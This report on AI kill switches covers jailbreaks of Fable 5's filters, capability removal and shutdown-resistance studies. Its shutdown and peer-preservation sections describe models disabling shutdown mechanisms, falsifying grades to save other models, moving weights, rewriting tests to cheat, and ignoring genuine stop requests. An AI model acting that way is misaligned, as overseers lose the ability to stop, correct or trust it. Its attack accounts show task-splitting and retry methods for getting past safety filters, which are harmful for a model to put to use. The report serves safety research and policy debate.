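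Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and start again whenever the filter blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. That is a large improvement, although many of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

Human attackers did better than the average figures suggest. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. In a public contest on a similarly protected Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, each limited to one task. The contest probably understates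 what a determined criminal could do, because contestants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a blocked conversation.

Anthropic's general test of harmful requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 gave a harmful answer to about 3.1% of the requests through the programming interface and 1.5% in the Claude app, where a system prompt adds further instructions. It refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive requests through the interface and 0.49% in the app. A request that Opus 4.8 answers does not count as a refusal, so these rates can be far lower than the 5% of sessions with a fallback. Mythos 5 scored almost the same as Fable 5 through the programming interface, which suggests that most of the protection in this test came from the model's training rather than the new filters.

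An attacker who can keep trying may get past a filter even if its miss rate is low. If a filter misses 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Suspending the account after five blocked attempts would cut that to about 5%, unless the attacker opens more accounts. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and developers fix flaws, but the calculation shows why a filter works better when combined with restrictions on users.

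Developers can also make a filter stricter. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that a small jailbreak should unlock only low-risk behaviour. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to the company, Amazon's bypass unlocked only requests within the margin. The repair targets that one technique, so its success is weak evidence of how the filter will handle the next one.

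In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, users of a leaked model generate new jailbreaks faster than a company can repair its filters. The company considers limiting its own model to approved customers, but withdraws it completely because it decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A developer can withdraw a model completely only while it controls every copy. Anyone who obtained Fable 5's weights could run the model without the classifiers and would have Mythos 5's abilities.

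## Building models with capabilities that can be removed

Removing a dangerous ability from a model's weights would help even when a filter fails or somebody steals the weights. But an ordinary model has no separate virology part that an engineer could delete.

### Why knowledge has no separate part

A language model learns by predicting text. For each passage, the training software compares the model's predictions with the words that follow and calculates the loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The full set of these effects is the gradient, which the software uses to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

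Training on a sentence about how influenza enters a cell adjusts weights that also help the model with grammar, chemistry and cooking. After billions of passages, the model's knowledge of viruses is spread over weights that have many other uses, so setting them to zero would damage many of its other abilities.

Researchers call this sharing entanglement. To test how much it matters, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on the same Wikipedia text but varied how strongly the training separated biology from everything else. They then used three standard methods to remove biology from the models. For the same loss of biology, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much general ability as the least-separated one under two of the methods, and about three-quarters as much under the third.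 The separation may have changed the models in other ways too, but the data and removal methods stayed the same, so entanglement is the most likely cause of the difference. Removing biology damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry more than knowledge of distant ones.

The experiment suggests that a developer who may want to remove a subject later should keep it apart while the model is learning it.

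### Confining a subject to chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes a way to train a model so that a capability can be removed later. The developer marks the training text on a subject and chooses a small set of weights to store what the model learns from it. When the model trains on marked text, the software multiplies the gradient by zero for all or most of the other weights, so those weights don't update. After training, the developer sets the chosen weights to zero to remove the capability.

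A model with two weights can show the effect. Suppose it must learn one fact about viruses, and its confidence in the right answer is g + v, where g is a general weight and v is reserved for virology. Training should bring the sum to 1, so the loss is ½(1 − g − v)². Both weights start at zero, and each training passage adds half of the remaining error, 1 − g − v, to every weight that is allowed to change.

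| Training | g | v | Confidence left after deleting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: one passage updates both weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routed: three marked passages update only v | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| One unmarked passage then updates both weights | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

In the routed case, v rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. When the unmarked passage arrives, the error is only 0.125, so the general weight learns very little from it. If that passage had come first, g would have risen to 0.5. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved weights predict a subject well, little error remains for the other weights to learn from, even in unmarked text.

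Absorption is the main advantage over filtering marked text out of the training data. A developer will never find every passage about viruses. If a filter misses one, the model learns from it and the knowledge goes into the general weights.

The largest language model in the 2024 experiments had 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers marked only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology text (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its virology ability with 20 steps on two biology samples. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text, so the model was worse at virology but had not lost the ability entirely.

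#### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the collateral damage. Text they had marked as biology updated only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for a random tenth of the other text, so the model learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole model normally.

They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, and reserved 1.5% to 3% of each layer for biology. Deleting the reserved part left the model slightly worse at general subjects, as if it had been trained with 5% less computing power. By another measure, the method slowed general learning by 6%. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, a penalty of that size would equal $50 million to $60 million.

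The researchers then measured how much more biology training the model needed to match one that had never lost the subject. They compared the result with those for RMU, an older method that alters a finished model, and for models that had never seen the marked text.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
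| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker needed about two-thirds of that amount, or 92 million tokens, to restore the model's knowledge of biology after masking, but only a tenth after RMU. This is good evidence that masking removed most of the knowledge, although an attacker could easily collect 92 million tokens of biology.

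Shilov and colleagues also measured absorption, using a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unmarked, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unmarked text. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, while virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

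### Modules that a developer can switch back on

Masking gives the developer two versions of a model, one with a particular subject and one without it. But a hospital laboratory might need virology and not nuclear physics, while a security company might need neither. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several subjects at once, under the name GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

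GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiment, the researchers froze the general weights only about half the time, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen while the module learns. Freezing them more often isolates a subject better but makes the model worse at that subject when the module is on.

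The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model has four modules that can each be on or off, so a single training run gives 16 versions of it. Producing the same 16 by leaving out data would take 16 training runs. The modules still worked when all four were on, although the model had never trained that way.

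#### How much goes when a module goes

Roland and colleagues scored a model's ability in a subject as the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training.

In a smaller test on children's stories, removing the module for stories about deadlines reduced the score on them to 0.61. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, meaning it predicted them as well as an ordinary model about two-thirds of the way through training. Most of what it takes to predict a story about a deadline also appears in other stories, so removal can take away only what is specific to a subject.

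GRAM did better than data filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers removed labels at random from half the training data, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). Real labeling mistakes, however, are likely to cluster in hard cases, such as a chemistry paper with one paragraph on a toxin, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

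The team trained models at seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but they still did better than the smaller models. A regulator who worries about what a model can help someone do should look at its absolute performance, which the comparison with an ordinary model doesn't show.

Some of the evidence is also limited. The attackers in these tests had only about half a million tokens to restore a subject, and the researchers measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task. No one yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

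#### Adapters and independent experts

A simpler alternative is to train the general model without the sensitive text, freeze it, and then train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. Roland and colleagues found that adapters removed and restored single subjects about as well as GRAM, but the model's performance fell when several adapters were switched on together. Adapters also lost their advantage when some sensitive text was unlabeled, because that text had gone into the general model. An adapter is probably the easier choice for a developer that wants to offer one sensitive subject to a few customers, since it doesn't require a new way of training the main model.

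*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger modular model built at Ai2, a non-profit research institute. It was designed to let publishers and other owners of private data contribute to a model without handing over their text, and withdraw later. Each owner trains an "expert" module on its own data alongside a frozen copy of a public model. A router, a small component that chooses modules for each piece of text, then combines them. The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at once.

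When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. Removing an expert removes all influence of its data, because no other part of the model has trained on that data.

That guarantee covers data but not skills. On programming tests, the public model scored 1.1 by itself, the code expert 21.0 and the maths expert 15.8. If a developer removed the code expert to disable programming, much of the ability might survive in the maths expert. With such a model, a developer could easily comply with an order to stop using someone's data, but to comply with an order to disable a skill, they would have to find every module that contributes to it.

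Some architectures sort knowledge into compartments without a separate owner for each. *LoKiFormer* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose memory is divided into "knowledge fields". Removing one field cut the model's algebra performance by 31.8% and mainly affected that subject. This helps researchers locate knowledge, but a switch that leaves about two-thirds of a capability in place would be of little use in an emergency.

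#### Removing a habit

Routing has also worked on a larger ordinary model, where it targeted a kind of behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training by cheating. They gave a finished model two adapters, one of them disposable, and trained it further. Whenever a monitor caught the model cheating, only the disposable adapter learned from that attempt.

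In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating. With both adapters on, the model cheated that way in up to 38% of attempts. When the researchers removed the disposable adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. Penalising the model for cheating worked much less well, because the model switched to a subtler trick that the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of attempts.

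The researchers obtained a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter model by training it on recordings of a stronger model's work that included cheating. But the model learned to cheat during the same training that isolated the habit. The method can't isolate knowledge of virology that a model learned months earlier.

### Removing knowledge after training

Most models in use today have no removable modules, so a developer that needs to remove something must change the finished weights. Research on this problem, known as machine unlearning, goes back to at least 2015. A 2021 proposal was to train several models on separate shares of the data and combine their answers, so that a developer could remove a share by dropping the model trained on it. For large language models, researchers turned to methods that take less computation, which briefly retrain the finished model.

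RMU, a typical example published in 2024, pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the model processes dangerous text and keeps that activity largely unchanged for harmless text. Afterwards the model does badly on tests of the dangerous subject. A related method, circuit breaking, redirects the internal activity so that it no longer resembles what the dangerous text originally produced.

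Unlearning methods can appear to remove a capability, but further training can bring most of it back. Cloud and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect on a small model by training it on 64 stories about the removed topic. Roland and colleagues mostly reversed a newer method, MaxEnt, by training on 512 short samples.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breaking to a model that knew about biological threats, then trained it on Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly failed. Since the articles were not about biological threats, the knowledge must have remained in the weights, and circuit breaking had only made it harder to reach. A customer who adapted such a model to write legal letters could accidentally restore access to the knowledge.

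Hiding knowledge is still useful when the weights stay with the developer. Customers of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the developer offers that service, so an attacker has to work through prompts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, while leaving the information out of training did not. Unlearning takes hours or days rather than months, so it may be the only change to the weights that a company could make in response to an emergency order.

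### Leaving the data out

The most durable way on record to remove a capability is to keep the model from learning the subject in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a second classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training run's computing power, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

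The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still resisted the training after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. The step counts are not comparable with those in the masking experiments, because each step here contained far less biology. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which someone could rent for perhaps a hundred dollars, and a well-funded group could train for much longer.

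Filtering also did not stop the models from answering questions well about a relevant paper when the researchers put its abstract into the prompt. None of the protections, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The method is also permanent. If a vaccine laboratory needs the missing knowledge, the developer has to train another model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models could partly get around this by giving trusted users access to a database of the withheld material. The model's ability to use what it reads then becomes an advantage, and the developer can revoke access to the database in seconds. But a model that looks up the material is probably not as good as one that has learned the field.

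| Method | Largest model shown | What the researchers removed | Can the developer restore it? | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | Biology | Yes, by keeping the reserved weights | As good as leaving the data out |
| GRAM modules | 5 billion | Combinations of four technical subjects | Yes, one subject at a time | About as good as leaving the data out, against a small attack |
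| Adapters on a filtered model | 5 billion | The same subjects | Yes, but several together work less well | Similar to GRAM |
| FlexOlmo experts | 37 billion | News data | Yes | None reported |
| Routing during later training | 32 billion | Reward hacking | Yes | None reported |
| Circuit breaking | 6.9 billion | Knowledge of biological threats | Yes, by keeping the old weights | Poor |
| Leaving the data out | 6.9 billion | Knowledge of biological threats | Only with a new model or a database | Best on record |

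No one has published a test of removable dangerous knowledge on a model above 5 billion parameters. FlexOlmo and the 32-billion-parameter model are larger, but their developers removed news and cheating, respectively, rather than dangerous knowledge. Several frontier companies say they filter dangerous text out of their training data, but as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

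### Whether a law could require it

Of these methods, GRAM comes closest to the single-capability switch that the AI Kill Switch Act lists as a measure to consider. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module up gradually, which restored the model's capability in that module's subject while its general performance stayed the same.

The main obstacle is that a developer must choose the subject of each GRAM module before training begins, although it can switch the module off at once afterwards. If a model turned out to have a dangerous skill that nobody had foreseen, a company under an emergency order to remove it would have to rely on filters, unlearning or a new training run. A legal duty to build removable modules would therefore need a list of subjects that officials publish in advance, and it would protect only against the dangers on that list.

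#### Naming the capability

Officials would also have to describe each subject precisely enough for engineers to mark the training text. In the experiments, a "capability" was whatever a collection of documents contained. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic labels, and Roland and colleagues used scientific archives and their subject categories. A law is more likely to refer to an outcome, such as help with making a virus more contagious, which is not how papers are sorted in any archive.

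Engineers can train a classifier to find hazardous text, but it will make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology at a setting where only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A removable module keeps wrongly flagged text available to approved users, but the public version of the model would still be worse at harmless biology.

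Virology is a favourable case because it has its own journals and vocabulary. A law could reasonably name it and attach a reference collection of documents. "Deception" or "autonomy" would be nearly impossible to mark, because novels, history books and business correspondence are full of both.

#### Separating software flaws from programming

The ability to find flaws in software set off the June 2026 shutdown, and it is much harder to isolate than knowledge of virology. A programmer who checks whether a form can accept an overlong name is looking for the same flaw that an attacker would exploit, and the difference is often what each does after finding it.

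Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card, the company classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use and detecting vulnerabilities as ordinary dual use with frequent harmless applications. For later public models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block most requests in the first group. A filter can distinguish between these requests, but the weights that support the two activities probably overlap almost completely, because writing an exploit requires understanding the flaw.

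Whether training can separate a skill from the rest of a model depends on where the skill comes from. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, there was no distinct set of security text to label, and a cybersecurity module would have learned very little while the skill developed in the general weights.

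In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blogger suspects instead that the improvement came largely from explicit training on such tasks, though the developer is in a better position to know what it trained on. Such training would make the skill easier to isolate, because a developer could route the security exercises to a disposable adapter, much as Ward and colleagues did with cheating. Even if the blogger is right, removing the adapter would take away only what the exercises added to a model that was already strong at programming.

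The GRAM experiment doesn't settle the question, although cybersecurity was one of its four subjects. It trained the module on security research papers and tested how well the model predicted more of them, but it trained the general weights on a large collection of source code. A model without the module would have less knowledge of published attacks, but it might be just as good at detecting that a program never checks the length of its input.

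#### Rebuilding what is missing

A capable model might also reconstruct what its developer removed, though how much it could reconstruct should depend on the subject. Scientists needed experiments to learn which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air, but everything a model needs to find a flaw in a program may be in the program itself. Removal therefore looks more promising for subjects that rest on recorded facts than for skills that consist mainly of careful reasoning.

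None of the experiments directly tested whether a model can work out a removed field from neighbouring ones. The models were too small to reason that way, and Shilov and colleagues say theirs were too small even to get meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. Larger models remained better than smaller ones at removed subjects, which suggests that the problem will grow with model size, since a larger model can infer more from neighbouring fields.

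A more immediate way for a model to regain removed knowledge is to look it up. A model with a web browser can find published papers, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that models can use them. When a reader of the LessWrong post by Roland and colleagues raised this objection, the reply was that removal would still help, because an attacker would have to feed the model large amounts of virology, which takes computing power and which the developer of a hosted model could watch for. This is a fair reply for hosted models, since the material has to pass through the developer's systems, but monitoring offers no protection once somebody else is running the weights.

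The strongest arrangement for a hosted model would be to remove a subject from the model and add a filter to catch attempts to put it back. A law could reasonably require developers to do this for a few subjects, such as virology, if the results hold for much larger models. Requiring them to remove a model's capability with software flaws would, at present, also make it worse at programming.

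## Whether an AI system lets itself be switched off

Most of the controls described so far rely on an AI system not resisting when people stop or restrict it. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Semafor warned that it could be tricky to implement because clever models can anticipate a shutdown and resist it. The worry is older than language models. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

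### Why a goal is a reason to keep running

An AI system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. A program that always picks the action most likely to achieve its goal will rank actions that keep it running above actions that let someone stop it, because it can't pursue the goal once it is stopped. Researchers call self-preservation "instrumentally convergent" because it is a useful step towards almost any goal.

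Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument considers one goal at a time. A system that also gives weight to people's wishes might rank obeying a stop instruction above finishing its task. Whether it resists depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which the argument doesn't specify. The argument is a reason to test for resistance, but it can't predict how often a particular model will resist.

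### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the question as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for the human. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

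Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's expected results are:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2;
- switching off: 0;
- deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether its action would help or harm. This is because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm.

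People make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the human chooses wrongly, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20), or 6 − 14e. The robot should still defer unless the human errs more than 43% of the time.

A more confident robot gains less from deferring. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9 and the bad one 0.1, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e.

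| | Good outcome 60% likely | Good outcome 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | −2 | 7 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring to a human who never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Error rate above which deferring is no longer best | 43% | 18% |

With a human who errs 20% of the time, the confident robot does slightly better by bypassing her. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Their own model of human error is more favorable to the human than a fixed error rate, because it makes mistakes less likely when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

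The robot's confidence may be misplaced. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that a system with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore instructions, and systems with badly mistaken beliefs are the ones people most need to correct. A system can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine in *Corrigibility* a system whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

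### Designs meant to accept a shutdown

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

They then studied the simplest case, a system with a shutdown button. The programmers give it points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. It is hard to choose how many points shutting down should earn. Suppose the work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The system can lower that chance to 10%, or raise it to 90%, by giving up one point's worth of work.

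| Points for shutting down | Leaving the button alone | Making a press less likely | Making a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | **8.4** | 3.6 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the system does best by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the system does best by getting the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward for continuing to run, so the system has no reason to influence the button, even if doing so would take almost no effort. The main objection is that an indifferent system also has no reason to look after the button. Carey and Everitt point out that it need not preserve the shutdown mechanism or avoid creating helper programs that ignore it.

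*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which is similar to the bottom row. If the AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than go on to do harm. The paper acknowledges that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but considers this less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility, which extends indifference to systems that learn by trial and error. If staff keep stopping a warehouse robot near the loading dock, it may learn to associate the dock, or the person holding the switch, with lower rewards. Their method adjusts the learning so that interruptions don't change the robot's estimates of what its actions are worth. It has the same weakness as indifference, since the robot still has no reason to report a broken switch.

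The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected result of continuing to run will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers the expected result of stopping will try to get it pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent could learn from a shutdown request that people have seen a danger it missed. That reply works only if the agent trusts the people asking, much as in the off-switch game.

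Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, but to do as well as they can within whatever length they get. Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games, where the agents collect coins and pick the length of the game more or less at random. Thorstad objects that this imposes a "safety tax", a loss of performance for the sake of safety. If a short game yields one coin and a long game ten, an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects ten, while an agent that picks the length at random averages 5.5. The loss should be small for a business agent whose running time people set, and larger for one that has to keep itself running for months.

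### Palisade's experiment and the dispute over wording

Researchers have also tested whether existing models resist shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Palisade Research, an independent AI safety laboratory, describes the best-known experiment. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, the models received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer further problems. According to ZME Science, only OpenAI's models did so in the first runs, in May 2025.

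The later study covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that the models should comply even with the task unfinished, and to 2% when the model was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

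Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives very different figures for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade tried placing the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which may explain the difference.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers argued that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure that counted even looking around the file system before shutting down as a failure.

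| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Each result comes from 1,000 runs. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of its failures without a warning and in 89% of its rarer failures with one.

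Palisade accepts that ambiguity may play a part but says it "can't be the whole explanation". The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their version of the test and found that it worked less well than their own wording. They concluded that models are highly sensitive to wording, and didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

Their evidence makes a strong survival drive unlikely in this test, since a model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when told it would be wiped. But it doesn't rule out the theory. A commenter on their post objected that obeying a clear instruction shows only that the instruction outweighed the model's reason to keep going. Another replied that the aim of finishing a particular task explains the results without any general drive to survive. The distinction matters little to someone trying to stop an agent,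 since few customers would think to specify in advance that a shutdown takes priority over the assigned task.

### Models that protect other models

In a 2026 study, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether AI models would protect one another. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that they gave one model the job of grading a second model or managing the files that held the second model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the second model's shutdown. In their prompts, the researchers neither asked the first model to prevent the shutdown nor stressed the importance of its goal.

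All seven models protected their peers to some degree, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, or moving the weights to safety. When the peer was one it had worked well with, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal is easier to deal with than a falsified grade, because the person in charge knows at once that the job isn't done.

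*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the study on five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect, but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different numbers when they reran their own test on that model. The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who faced dismissal, and the models protected the human about as much. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are loyal to each other. One of several explanations the Berkeley team considered is that safety training may have given the models too broad an idea of harm.

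Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when alone and 31% when it had a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar increase in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Tests of a single agent may therefore understate the problem in companies that run agents in teams. These companies also shouldn't let one model decide, unchecked, whether another stops.

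### More realistic tests and newer models

All these scenarios were contrived, and models may have treated them as puzzles or fiction. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead used ordinary office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In some tasks the shortcut was to interfere with shutdown controls, and in others it was to take another team's budget or use someone else's account. Ten models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases.

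Stressing that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. A mid-task shutdown creates much the same situation because it leaves the agent no permitted way to finish.

The newest and largest test is *ShutdownMod* (2026). Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 trials on seven models, using two sets of programming tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In a smaller set of trials without that check, the researchers also hid fake stop requests in files the agents were reading. The right response to these was to carry on working.

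The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
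| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If stop messages carry no signature, any stranger can halt a model that obeys them all by planting text in a file. Fable 5 resisted the fake messages but also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check for a signature, it had no failures on this test. A company that wants its agents to stop when asked should give them a way to verify who is asking.

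In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the unfinished task first, and Kimi K3 treated a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to hurry. In most failures on the programming tasks, the agent issued its next command without openly refusing or asking for a delay.

Biyani and colleagues also had other models judge how easy it was to recognise the trials as tests. The developers' sessions looked much more like real use than the programming tasks did, yet four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, never failed to stop in them. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a model can be very good at stopping on request and still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

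### Switches that depend on the model's cooperation

A stop message works only if the model obeys it, and a shutdown script on a machine that the agent controls works only if the agent leaves the script alone. If the developer instead stops inference on its own servers, the agent receives no further output from the model, whether or not the model would have obeyed a request to stop. Carey and Everitt likewise treat obeying a request and shutting down as separate events in their mathematics, and a human can cause a shutdown even if the system doesn't obey a request.

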